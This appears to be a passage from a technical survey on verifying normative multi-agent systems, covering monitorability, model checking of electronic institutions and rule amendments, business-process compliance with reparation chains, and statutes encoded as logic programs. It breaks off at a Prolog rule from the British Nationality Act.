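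Bulling and colleagues also allow for monitors that make mistakes, such as a noisy camera that records something that never happened. In the work of Alechina and colleagues, queries always return true answers, so their guarantee against unfair punishment doesn't cover a camera that misreads 60 as 80.

With a limited budget, the motorway authority may have to choose between a few accurate cameras and many less accurate ones. It can enforce the exact limit in a few places with the accurate cameras, or a higher limit in more places with the others. Each option can catch violations that the other misses. Optimality doesn't help with this choice, because it compares norms for a fixed set of queries. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, studies how to choose the monitors, given a set of norms, the cost of each possible monitor and a limited budget.

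An authority that wants to prevent violations instead of fining them also has to intervene in time. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues point out in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm enforceable in theory may not be enforceable in practice.

### Violations that no finite observation can show

Even a monitor that sees every state sees only a finite part of one path. *The best a monitor can do* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2021) looks for the best monitor under this limit by replacing a property with its *strongest monitorable consequence*, the strongest property that follows from it and whose violations a monitor can always detect. For example, suppose a component must write data at some point, but only after opening a file. The strongest monitorable consequence is that it doesn't write before opening the file. A component that never writes also breaks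 the original rule, but a monitor can't establish this from a finite record.

Possibility goals are lost in the same way. If the rule requires that a component can still close a file after opening it, but only after writing to it, the monitor can check only that the component never closes the file without writing first, because a single run can't show whether closing was possible on some other run.

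A monitor cannot reach a verdict on the liveness goal "whoever waits eventually crosses". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) proposes that, to be useful, a monitor that never gives a false verdict must at minimum give a verdict on at least one path. No such monitor can do this for the property that an event happens only finitely often.

Aceto and colleagues also let a monitor use prior knowledge about the system. Suppose component A must never write immediately after closing a file, and the monitor records A closing the file, then component B writing, then A writing. This run breaks no rule. But if A and B are known to be independent, the two writes could also have happened in the opposite order, so the system can produce a violation. That is a good reason to repair the system, but it wouldn't justify a fine under the definition of Alechina and colleagues, because the actual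 run complied with the rule.

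## Model checking electronic institutions with existing tools

An electronic institution is software that sets the rules for how agents interact, as in an online auction. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) describes four parts. A shared framework lists the roles and the messages that agents may send. Scenes are conversations with a fixed protocol, such as the admission of a buyer. A network of scenes determines where an agent in a given role may go next. Norms add further duties, such as a winning bidder's duty to pay the seller. Outsiders may write the agents, so the institution's designers control only the rules.

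### Checking the structure of a scene

Huget and colleagues start from ISLANDER, a graphical editor for institutions. Their program extracts the graph of a scene and writes it in MABLE, a programming language for agents. MABLE's compiler then produces input for SPIN, a widely used model checker for LTL. The first example comes from Fishmarket, a model of the fish auction in the Spanish town of Blanes. A buyer requests admission, a staff agent accepts or refuses, and the buyer may ask again. The scene has five states, W0 to W4, and ends when the staff agent announces that the auction has closed.

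The scene should be able to end properly from every state. This is a possibility property, which LTL cannot express. Huget and colleagues therefore use SPIN to check the opposite claim, such as "once the scene is in W3, it never ends properly", and look for a counterexample, which is a run that passes through W3 and then ends properly. Their program generates one such claim per state and alerts the editor if SPIN fails to refute any of them. The method works because W3 describes the whole situation in the scene. If many states of a larger model shared that label, one successful run would not show that the scene could end properly from all of them.

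Designers can add their own claims, such as that an admitted buyer always eventually reaches the closing announcement. In the graph, this claim fails without a fairness assumption, because an admitted buyer can keep requesting admission indefinitely.

These checks cover the scene's structure but not the norms. A single agent represents the whole scene. Viganò and Colombetti (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Institutions*, also object that the translation treats norms about messages as if agents always obeyed them, so the checker can pass properties that fail and reject properties that hold.

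### A Dutch auction that may never end

Viganò and Colombetti built their own checker for institutions in which agents can break norms. Their language, FIEVeL, lists the powers and obligations that come with each role. A power is the ability to produce an official effect. For example, the message "sold" closes the auction only if the auctioneer sends it under the right conditions. An agent who uses a power despite a prohibition still produces the effect but commits a violation, whereas an agent without the power doesn't produce the effect.

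An amendment can prohibit unaffordable bids or withdraw the power to bid from customers without enough credit. Prohibited bids still count, so if two customers bid at the same price, the auctioneer must raise it even if only one of them can pay. If the amendment withdraws the power instead, only the affordable bid counts and the auctioneer sells the good. This regiments the norm inside the institution, but in separate work on sanctions, Viganò and Colombetti conclude that regimentation is not always viable.

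In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody bids. The model has four prices: too high for anyone, initial, medium and reserve. After a round with one bidder, the auctioneer must sell. After a round with several, the auctioneer must raise the price. If nobody bids, the auctioneer must lower the price or, at the reserve price, withdraw the good. Viganò and Colombetti checked three versions of the goal that the auction ends:

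- On all paths, the auctioneer eventually sells or withdraws the good. This failed, as they expected, because an auctioneer can ignore the rules.
- On all paths, somebody eventually violates a norm, or the auctioneer sells or withdraws the good. This failed too, which they did not expect.
- On some path, the auctioneer sells or withdraws the good before anyone has violated a norm. This held.

The third check guards against the second passing vacuously. If the norms contradicted each other, a violation would be unavoidable, and the second formula would be true even if no auction ever ended.

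The second check failed because the auction can loop even when everyone obeys the norms. Two customers bid at the initial price, so the auctioneer raises it to "too high". Nobody bids, so the auctioneer lowers it, and the same two customers bid again. The rules came from an earlier published description of the auction, and Viganò and Colombetti argue that the result also applies to that description.

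With three to six agents, the model had 64 to 550 reachable states. Checking all the properties took 0.005 to 0.040 seconds on a laptop.

### Checking the rules together with the agents

In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer include the agents' own programs in the check. They write the norms in the ORWELL language and use a version of Java Pathfinder, a model checker that runs Java programs and explores their alternative executions.

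Their agents sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two sticks to eat. If everyone picks up the right stick first and waits for the left one, nobody ever eats. The norms therefore tell odd-numbered agents to start with the right stick and even-numbered agents to start with the left. Violators lose their food, while agents that put both sticks down after eating get more. To save time, Dennis and colleagues checked three agents instead of five:

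| Property | Obedient agents | All start with the right stick | Nearly random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all hold a right stick, or all a left one, someone has already eaten | True (40 min, 8,214 states) | False (2 min, 432 states) | False (16 s, 46 states) |
| An agent on record as punished never has food | True (40 min, 8,214 states) | True (30 min, 5,622 states) | False (11 s, 57 states) |
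| An agent holding its sticks in the wrong order either has no food from then on or eventually gets a reward | True (67 min, 9,878 states) | True (62 min, 10,352 states) | True (15 h, 256,049 states) |

Checking the false properties took seconds or minutes because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to cover every run. The searches are slow for their size because each transition executes a lot of Java code.

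The obedient agents also exposed a bug in the organisation's code. At first, an agent that reached for a stick in a neighbour's hand got no reply. In some runs, it then assumed that it had the stick and reached for the other one, which broke the protocol. Random agents would probably not have revealed this, because the property being checked fails for them anyway. Testing agents that try to comply is therefore useful after an amendment, since the new rules may require information that the institution does not give them.

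### Operators for correct behaviour, and logic programs

Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004), in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, check formulas about time, knowledge and correct behaviour. Their example is a sender that transmits a bit to a receiver and waits for an acknowledgement. With the tool MCMAS, Lomuscio and Raimondi verify that once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender will always know that the receiver knows the bit. They also consider faulty variants in which the receiver forgets to acknowledge or may send faulty acknowledgements. If the receiver acknowledges a bit it never received, the formula is false, but the designer may still want to know whether the formula holds as long as the receiver works correctly.

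MCMAS has an operator for such questions. For example, Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi use it to state that, as long as player 1 functions correctly, players 1 and 2 can together force a win at any step. Viganò and Colombetti call the 2004 tool very efficient, but object that the designer has to list each agent's states and mark them by hand as correct or incorrect. After an amendment, someone has to redo these marks, and the tool cannot check whether they match the new rules.

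Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, replace the model checker with a solver for logic programs. The designer writes the institution as facts and rules, and the solver returns the solutions consistent with them, called answer sets. Each answer set can describe one possible history of the institution. The designer checks for a collision by adding the condition that one occurs. If no answer set satisfies this condition, no history of the chosen length contains a collision. Cliffe and colleagues see it as an advantage that the rules, questions and results are all in the same terms.

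Their language for institutions, InstAL, compiles into such programs, and Cliffe and De Vos (2008) report a proof that these programs match the formal model. *InstQL* (Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues, 2010) added a query language because InstAL helped designers express permissions and powers but not verify them. In *InstAL*, a later description by Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, the language covers collections of interacting normative systems.

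### A published claim that failed

NORMC, the model checker of Kaźmierczak and colleagues, stores the norms separately from the transitions of the model, so the user can change one without the other. They tested it on the conference example, which in their version has 62,500 states and 470,596 transitions. Ågotnes and colleagues had claimed that every agent repeatedly gets everything it needs if Agents 1, 2 and 3 obey the release rule. NORMC found no state in which this is true.

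The counterexample is an eight-step loop in which all four agents obey every rule. Agent 2 takes the printer, later swaps it for a scanner, and then swaps the scanner for the printer again. Agents 1, 2 and 3 never hold everything they need. The release rule specifies when an agent must let go of its equipment, but it does not stop agents from letting go too early. Since everyone complies in this loop, no group's compliance is sufficient under the rules as Kaźmierczak and colleagues encoded them. The published results about which groups are sufficient therefore do not hold for these rules.

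Kaźmierczak and colleagues then added a norm that forbids agents to release anything until they have everything they need. In a second run, compliance by Agents 1, 2 and 3 was sufficient, and every other sufficient group had to include all three. Compliance by Agents 1, 2 and 4 is therefore not sufficient, contrary to the original analysis.

### The bridge as a program

NuSMV is a model checker that accepts CTL formulas. In its language, the one-lane bridge looks roughly like this:

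```
MODULE main
IVAR mover : {moveA, moveB};
VAR  vA : {away, waiting, bridge};
     vB : {away, waiting, bridge};
ASSIGN
  init(vA) := away;
  init(vB) := away;
  next(vA) := case
    mover = moveB : vA;
    vA = away     : waiting;
    vA = waiting  : bridge;
    TRUE          : away;
  esac;
  next(vB) := case
    mover = moveA : vB;
    vB = away     : waiting;
    vB = waiting  : bridge;
    TRUE          : away;
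  esac;

-- norms
TRANS !(mover = moveA & vA = waiting & vB = bridge)  -- binds A
TRANS !(mover = moveB & vB = waiting & vA = bridge)  -- binds B

-- goals
CTLSPEC AG !(vA = bridge & vB = bridge)
CTLSPEC AG EF vA = bridge
CTLSPEC AG EF vB = bridge
```

The variable "mover" selects the vehicle that moves next. In each "case" list, NuSMV uses the first line whose condition is true. The lines up to "norms" describe which steps are physically possible, and each TRANS line removes some of them. The two TRANS lines make up the base rule, under which all three goals are true.

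Now suppose that the authority drops the base rule for B only. The designer deletes the second TRANS line and runs the check again. Both access goals still pass, but the first goal fails, with a counterexample such as this one:

| State | A | B | Step that led here | Legal before the amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | away | (start) | |
| 2 | waiting | away | A starts waiting | Yes |
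| 3 | bridge | away | A enters | Yes |
| 4 | bridge | waiting | B starts waiting | Yes |
| 5 | bridge | bridge | B enters | No |

The run has five states and four steps. No shorter run leads to a collision, because each vehicle has to move twice to get onto the bridge. There are two other runs of the same length, in which B starts waiting before A enters. NuSMV normally prints only the variables that have changed since the previous state, so the reader has to carry the other values forward.

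To find the cause, the designer looks for the first step that the old rules forbade, which here is the last one. If the old rules had allowed every step, the goal would have failed before the amendment too. A complies throughout the run, so stricter enforcement against A would not prevent this collision. If B could not physically take the last step, for example because a barrier still blocks the entrance, the model is wrong and the designer has to correct it before drawing any conclusion. For a liveness goal, the designer also has to find the state where the counterexample's loop begins.

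### Re-checking after an amendment

The earlier results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Compare the rules.** Adding a TRANS line can only tighten the rules, and deleting one can only loosen them. Unless a separate comparison shows otherwise, treat an edited line as a replacement.
2. **Look for dead ends, unless the amendment only loosens the rules.** SPIN does this by default, and NuSMV has a command that tests whether every state has a next step.
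3. **Replay the stored runs.** These are old counterexamples and the paths that proved possibility goals.
4. **Run the goals that this kind of amendment can break**, according to the preservation table.
5. **Test the goals that passed for vacuity.**
6. **Store the new runs** together with the model, the rules, the fairness assumptions and the version of the tool.

Dead ends come early because they can make later verdicts unreliable, as with the politeness rule.

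Replaying a run is much faster than searching, because the program only has to test whether each recorded step is legal under the new rules. For example, the authority may have kept a record of the collision that led it to adopt the base rule: A starts waiting, A enters, B starts waiting, B enters. After B's exemption, all four steps are legal, so the replay alone shows that the amendment is unsafe. But if the authority exempts A instead, the last step is still illegal and the replay fails, even though a collision in which A enters second has become possible. The full check is therefore still needed when a replay fails. A successful replay does prove that a possibility goal holds, provided the rules leave no dead ends.

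Besides testing individual goals for vacuity, designers can check for properties that any institution should have. Viganò and Colombetti propose a library of these, including the property that every event the rules define can happen. An amendment that removes the last way to trigger an event would fail this check even if nobody had written a goal about that event. For goals about compliant behaviour, a pair of checks like theirs for the auction shows whether anyone can reach the goal without a violation.

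The procedure assumes that only the norms have changed. If the physical model also changes, for example because vehicles can now break down on the bridge, the old verdicts can no longer be reused unless a simulation relation connects the two models.

### When there are too many states

Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, which researchers call state explosion. Forty variables can give about 1.1 trillion states, and at 5 bytes each, the complete list would fill about 5.5 terabytes. In the Dutch auction, each additional agent roughly doubled the number of reachable states. If this continued, 30 agents would give about 9 billion.

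*Symbolic search* handles whole sets of states at once. A binary decision diagram represents a set as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables. In the 40-variable model, a given variable is true in about 550 billion states, but the diagram for that set contains only one question. The verdicts remain exact, but the designer can't predict how much memory the search will need, because some sets require enormous diagrams. Viganò and Colombetti found that building the diagram for their auction directly tended to be extremely slow. They used another solver to list the possible transitions first and then renumbered the states, which reduced the number of variables for six agents from 42 to 10.

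*Abstraction* merges states that differ only in details the goal does not need. Suppose twenty vehicles share the bridge and none may enter while another is on it. To prove that A never collides, the designer only needs to record A's position and whether any other vehicle is on the bridge, which gives six combinations instead of about 3.5 billion states. If the smaller model simulates the larger one, guarantees about all paths carry over. But a counterexample may not exist in the full model, so the designer has to replay it there. Checking fewer agents is not an abstraction in this sense, so the results of Dennis and colleagues for three agents do not prove anything about five.

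*Bounded search* looks only for counterexamples of up to k steps. After B's exemption, a search with k = 3 finds no collision, but one with k = 4 does. Bounded search often finds errors quickly, but finding none proves that none exist only if k is large enough. On the bridge, k = 8 is enough for safety goals, because there are nine states and the vehicles can get to any reachable state in at most eight steps. Woźna, Lomuscio and Penczek (2004) adapted bounded search to formulas about knowledge and about correct and incorrect behaviour. An answer set program that covers histories of a fixed length can also miss errors that take more steps.

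None of these methods avoids the worst-case complexity of model checking. Lomuscio and colleagues note that, for models written as compact programs, checking formulas about time, knowledge and correct behaviour is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL, and that adding formulas about what groups can do makes it EXPTIME-complete.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Galimullin and colleagues name three tools for ATL and its extension with knowledge, MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN, citing publications from 2017, 2019 and 2025 respectively. They also list applications of the two logics to electronic voting, autonomous submarines and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain. Both logics assume a fixed model, so a designer checking an amendment with them has to build the amended model and run the tool again. NORMC can apply a separate set of norms to the same model, but Kaźmierczak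 and colleagues wrote it as a prototype for teaching and research, without the usual symbolic methods for large models.

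## Checking a process against obligations and their fallback duties

Suppose a telephone company has a procedure for handling complaints, and the regulator issues a new code. Someone has to check whether employees who follow the procedure will meet the code. Researchers call this problem business process compliance. Many of the rules set deadlines and specify what has to happen if someone misses one. Such rules are awkward to express as a set of forbidden transitions.

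A process model consists of tasks and of connectors that determine their order. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori 2014) gives an example in which task A comes first, followed by either C or B. After B, tasks D and E both take place, in either order. The process has three runs: A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D. A process *fully complies* with a set of rules if every run complies, and *partially complies* if at least one does. These definitions again use the quantifiers "on all paths" and "on some path", but here every run ends. If a company removes an optional branch from its procedure, full compliance survives, but partial compliance may not.

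### How long an obligation lasts

To check a run, one has to know when each obligation is in force and what fulfils it. Governatori distinguishes three basic kinds, and illustrates them with the Australian telecommunications code of 2012:

| Kind | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Something at one moment | Acknowledge a complaint made by telephone immediately |
| Achievement | Something at least once before a deadline | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
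| Maintenance | Something throughout an interval | Take no credit action over a disputed amount while the complaint is being investigated |

Suppose an obligation to bring about p is in force from task n to task m of a run. The run violates a maintenance obligation if p is false after at least one of these tasks, but it violates an achievement obligation only if p is false after all of them. Prohibitions are usually maintenance obligations to avoid something.

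An achievement obligation is *preemptive* if an action taken before it came into force can fulfil it. Australian law requires a report on certain movements of currency at any time before the movement, so an early report fulfils the obligation. An obligation to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

An obligation is *perdurant* if it persists after a violation and non-perdurant if it lapses. For example, if a company has a perdurant obligation to acknowledge a complaint within two days and misses the deadline, it still has to acknowledge the complaint and may also owe a penalty.

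Every run ends, and every obligation is due by the end of the run, so we can always determine from a finite record whether a run complies. The check therefore needs no fairness assumption.

### Reparation chains

Legal rules often state what to do after a violation. Logicians call these rules contrary-to-duty obligations, and critics faulted standard deontic logic for handling them badly (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, *Deontic Logic*, 2013). *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced an operator for them, written ⊗. The chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c means that a is obligatory. If someone violates a, then b becomes obligatory and makes up for the violation, and c does the same for a violation of b.

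Fulfilling any one of a, b and c satisfies the chain, as it would satisfy "a or b or c", but the chain also ranks them, with a preferable to b and b to c.

Rule books seldom contain whole chains. They contain separate norms, possibly in different sections, which the logic merges:

1. After an invoice, the customer must pay within 7 days.
2. After an invoice that the customer has not paid within 7 days, the customer must pay with 5% interest.
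3. After an invoice that the customer has paid neither within 7 days nor with interest, the contract must end.

Norms 1 and 2 combine into "after an invoice: pay within 7 days ⊗ pay with interest". Norm 3 applies when both duties have failed, so its duty goes at the end. Governatori and Rotolo argue that only the merged norm expresses what the separate norms mean within the system.

The logic also simplifies chains. If the same duty occurs twice, the logic removes the later occurrence, because anyone who reaches it has already failed to fulfil that duty. The chain a ⊗ not a is always satisfied, since violating a is itself the compensation. An amendment that produces such a chain therefore leaves a rule that no run can violate without compensating.

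*A conceptually rich model of business process compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo) extended chains to different types of obligation, so each link can have its own deadline. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) later showed that a substantial fragment of the logic translates into classical modal logic.

A run is *strongly compliant* if it violates no obligation, and *weakly compliant* if it compensates for every violation. These terms describe a single run, whereas full and partial compliance depend on how many of a process's runs comply. When describing his software, however, Governatori calls a process "weakly compliant" if at least one of its runs complies, which is partial compliance under his own definition.

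### Deleting the middle duty

For example, a customer must pay a €1,000 invoice by day 7. If they don't, they must pay €1,050, including interest, by day 30, and if they miss that deadline too, the contract must end by day 40. Each duty lapses once it is violated. If the parties delete the duty to pay with interest, a missed payment leads straight to the end of the contract.

| Run | Original chain | Middle duty deleted |
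|---|---|---|
| Customer pays €1,000 on day 5 | Strongly compliant | Strongly compliant |
| Customer pays €1,050 on day 10, contract continues | Weakly compliant | Not compliant |
| Customer pays €1,050 on day 10, contract ends on day 35 | Weakly compliant | Weakly compliant |
| Customer pays €1,000 on day 10, contract continues | Not compliant | Not compliant |
| Customer never pays, contract ends on day 35 | Weakly compliant | Weakly compliant |

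The contract is now shorter, but fewer runs are weakly compliant. One fulfilled duty is enough to satisfy a chain, so removing a link can only take away ways of satisfying it. Repealing the whole chain can only add weakly compliant runs, because the chain no longer has to be satisfied.

This amendment differs from forbidding one more transition. Paying €1,050 on day 10 is still allowed, and whether the run complies depends on what happens up to 30 days later, so no single step has gone from legal to illegal. To get the same effect by forbidding transitions, the modeller would have to split the states to record the missed deadline, then forbid the step in which day 40 passes with the contract still running.

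The amendment also changes when the duty to end the contract applies. Under the original chain, it came into force only after day 30. It now comes into force after day 7, in place of the duty to pay interest. The set of strongly compliant runs stays the same because the primary duty has not changed, so any guarantee about people who never violate a rule needs no new check.

The results on tightening apply to weakly compliant runs. The guarantee "the supplier gets paid or the contract ends" survives the deletion, but the possibility goal "a customer who misses day 7 can still keep the contract" does not. If the supplier's procedure has a branch for late payment with interest but no task for ending a contract, that branch no longer complies, and the procedure drops from full to partial compliance.

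These results depend on how compensation is defined. Governatori's definition is recursive, so ending the contract compensates for the missed interest and thereby for the missed payment. He mentions a stricter version, in which a violated duty cannot compensate for anything, even if a later duty compensates for it. In that version, the customer who never pays is not compliant under the original chain, even when the contract ends. After the deletion, the same run is weakly compliant, because ending the contract now compensates for the missed payment directly. The amendment then adds some acceptable runs and removes others, so the designer has to treat it as a replacement.

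The type of the primary duty matters too. Here it lapses after day 7, so once the interest duty is gone, the chain no longer requires a late customer to pay anything. If the parties want the debt to survive, they must make the primary duty perdurant.

Finally, other rules may refer to the deleted duty. Governatori's rule language allows a condition such as "if the customer is obliged to pay interest", which might trigger a duty to send a statement. If the interest duty is deleted, this second rule no longer triggers the duty to send a statement, even though the amendment doesn't mention that duty.

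### What the checker does at each task

The rule language, FCL, writes a norm as a list of conditions followed by its effect, which may be a reparation chain. It also handles exceptions, which let one rule override another. The company's analysts annotate each task in the process model with the facts it brings about, such as "invoice sent". Governatori's program, Regorous, then does the following:

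1. Generate a run of the process.
2. Go to the next task and add its effects to the facts so far. If a new fact contradicts an old one, keep the new one.
3. Use the rules to find out which obligations these facts bring into force.
4. Add them to the obligations carried over from the previous task.
5. Determine which obligations the run has fulfilled, which it has violated and which are still pending. For each violation, check whether the run has compensated for it.
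6. Repeat from step 2 until the run ends, then continue with the next run.

For the customer who pays €1,050 on day 10, the original chain gives:

| Event | Facts afterwards | Duty to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends invoice | unpaid | Pay €1,000 by day 7 | Pending |
| Day 7 passes | unpaid, overdue | Pay €1,050 by day 30 | Primary duty violated, compensation pending |
| Customer pays €1,050 | paid with interest, overdue | Pay €1,050 by day 30 | Fulfilled, violation compensated |

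After the middle duty is deleted, the second row triggers the duty to end the contract instead. The payment does not fulfil that duty, so the duty stays pending and becomes an uncompensated violation if the run ends with the contract still in place.

Regorous reports a process as compliant if every run fulfils its obligations or compensates for its violations. A process in which staff miss every deadline but always pay the penalty would therefore pass. A company that wants to avoid violations has to check for strong compliance separately.

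Governatori tested Regorous on an actual rule change, the new telecommunications code that took effect in September 2012. Operators had to attest their compliance every year from April 2013. In May and June 2012, his team translated the code's section on complaints into 176 rules by hand. These contained 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones, so deadlines were by far the most common requirement.

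The industry partner had no formal process models, so its experts first worked with the researchers to model the existing procedures. Regorous found several places where these procedures would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these problems, but others were new to its analysts, who confirmed they were real. The team then revised the procedures and added new ones that the code required. Five of the six resulting models took seconds to check. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

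The case study shows that the method can find real faults before a new code takes effect, but it involved one company and one section of a code, and the tool's developers carried it out. The verdicts also depend on the manual translation of the code and on the annotations. If a task is annotated as acknowledging the complaint but the employee forgets to do so, the program cannot detect the omission.

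### Which checks are hard

Regorous goes through the runs one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the process. The largest model has eleven decision points with two branches and one with three, which allows up to 6,144 combinations of choices, ignoring loops.

In some cases, algorithms can check compliance without listing the runs. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) compares eight versions of the problem for loop-free processes whose branches nest properly. The versions differ in whether there is one obligation or several, whether obligations are always in force or conditional, and whether they refer to single facts (or their negations) or to logical formulas. None of the versions includes fallback duties.

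| Obligations | Does every run comply? | Does some run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, single facts | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Several, always in force, single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, single facts | Polynomial time | Unknown in 2021 |
| Several, conditional, single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any of the above, but with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

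Several of the hardness results come from *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen (2015). It shows that checking full compliance with one conditional obligation that uses formulas is coNP-complete, and that checking partial compliance with several conditional obligations is NP-complete, even if the obligations use only single facts. In a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample (here a single violating run) is easy to verify, but nobody knows a fast way to establish in every case that none exists.

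When there are several obligations about single facts, full compliance is easier to check than partial compliance because a checker can take the obligations one at a time. If every run meets the first obligation and every run meets the second, then every run meets both. Partial compliance can't be checked this way because a run that meets one obligation may violate another, so the checker has to find a combination of choices that satisfies all of them at once.

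Checking full compliance is hard even for a single obligation that is always in force, when that obligation can be a formula. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a process with a two-way choice for each variable, where one branch makes the variable true and the other false. An initial task gives every variable a value, so the formula is always either true or false. The only obligation is to keep the formula true throughout. The process fully complies exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

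*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method for checking a process against conditional obligations about single facts. The method represents the process as a tree of nested blocks. It works from the smallest blocks upwards, combining what each contributes to a possible violation instead of listing the process's runs.

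A small change of wording can therefore affect how much computation the check takes. "The customer must pay" refers to one fact, whereas "the customer must pay or return the goods" needs a formula. The modeller can avoid the formula here by annotating both the payment and return tasks with a new fact, "settled", and requiring that fact instead.

### Can temporal logic represent legal duties?

Regorous uses a special logic of norms instead of LTL. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Governatori defends this choice with a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

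- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. This gives it a defence for collecting the personal information, but it never had permission to do so. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal too, and nothing in the act excuses it. About a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori consulted, including judges and professors, agreed with this conclusion without hesitation.

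He then translates the act into LTL. A prohibition on p becomes "always not p". Deontic logic usually treats a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so permission for p becomes "not always not p", which is equivalent to "eventually p". This gives four formulas:

- If there is no court order, personal information is never collected, or a collection occurs and destruction follows.
- If there is a court order, personal information is eventually collected.
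- If personal information is never collected, medical information is never collected.
- If personal information is eventually collected, medical information is eventually collected.

The company's run satisfies all four. The company collects personal information without a court order and then destroys it. The prohibition on medical information has no effect because the company collected personal information. A checker would therefore accept a run that the lawyers considered illegal.

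Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. To be allowed to do something is not the same as going to do it. They describe the three kinds of run directly, here with "order", "personal", "medical" and "destroyed" for the relevant facts:

- *Fully compliant*: always (order, or neither personal nor medical).
- *Weakly compliant*: eventually (personal and not order); always (if personal and not order, then eventually destroyed); and always (if not order, then not medical).
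- *Violating*: eventually (not order, and either medical, or personal without destroyed at that point or later).

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes, and the company's run is correctly classed as a violation. So LTL can distinguish legal runs from illegal ones in this example.

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox affects one formalisation and not LTL as such. He still objects that people must first work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match, so they do all the legal reasoning outside the logic. He also points out that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic. Broersen and colleagues likewise say the old view that permission is merely the absence of prohibition is naive, and note that deontic logicians now distinguish several kinds of permission.

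The reply by Alechina and colleagues is convincing for checking a fixed set of rules, but Governatori's objection has more force when rules are amended. Suppose the legislature adds that anyone may collect personal information in an emergency. Under the act's last section, this also permits collecting medical information. Someone then has to replace all five occurrences of "order" in the formulas above with "order or emergency". An editor who thinks only of personal information may leave the medical clauses unchanged, and the checker will then report lawful behaviour as a violation.

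A modeller can reduce this risk by defining the fact "may collect" once and using it in every formula, but someone still has to derive that definition from the act and derive it again after each amendment.

### Deriving the duties first, then translating them

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this step with DeoTEL, a logic that adds operators for time, obligation and prohibition to answer set programming, the kind of logic programming behind InstAL. DeoTEL treats a permission as explicit evidence against a prohibition, and a default prohibition applies unless there is such a permission. A modeller can therefore write the privacy act as two default prohibitions, plus the rules "a court order permits collecting personal information" and "permission to collect personal information permits collecting medical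 information". The emergency amendment then takes one more rule, and the permission to collect medical information follows automatically.

Soldà and colleagues make duties last with a *repeater*, which renews a statement at every step until a stopping condition occurs or another rule cancels it. In their example, someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test. The repeater creates a new quarantine duty at each step, so the duty continues after the first violation and each day outside is a separate violation.

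An achievement obligation, such as reporting the quarantine before the negative test, needs different treatment because not having reported yet is no violation. Here the repeater carries a conditional statement that if the person reports now or the deadline arrives now, reporting is obligatory now. The duty therefore appears only once, when the person fulfils it or runs out of time. A further rule can impose a fine, payable by the end of the month, for each day outside quarantine, and another can cancel the quarantine duties when the lockdown ends.

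Duties can also conflict. Suppose people who break quarantine are forbidden to report that they are in quarantine. If someone puts off the report until the deadline and is outside then, they are both obliged to report and forbidden to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL accepts it as long as the run records whether the person reported, and counts one of the two norms as violated.

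Because DeoTEL is this expressive, deciding whether a set of its formulas has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require an exponential amount of memory. But Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment for which the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, and which a program can translate into LTL formulas of polynomial size. The fragment's rules let facts depend only on the present and previous steps, offer no alternative conclusions, and contain no circular support, in which facts justify each other. They report that the fragment still covers all the examples in their paper.

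The translation turns the rules for each fact into a statement that the fact holds exactly when at least one of those rules produces it. A new rule for an existing fact therefore changes an old LTL formula instead of adding another. A designer who amends the rules has to run the translation again and can't assume that every added rule makes the constraints stricter.

The result narrows the dispute by showing that LTL can express the temporal constraints for these rules once another logic determines which duties apply. Soldà and colleagues have so far treated only a single agent and leave the implementation to future work, so there is no case study comparable to the one for Regorous.

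## Statutes as programs and the checking of amendments

Many statutes mainly define who has a legal status or how much somebody owes. A program can work out either from the facts of a case. Checking an amendment then means comparing the answers of two programs, one for the old statute and one for the new.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned most of a 1981 statute on citizenship into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The complete Act came to about 500 rules, and a working version ran about 150 of them. In simplified form, the first rule looks like this, where "commencement" is the day the Act came into force:

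```
citizen(X) if born_in_uk(X, Date), Date >= commencement,
              parent(P, X), citizen_or_settled(P, Date)
```

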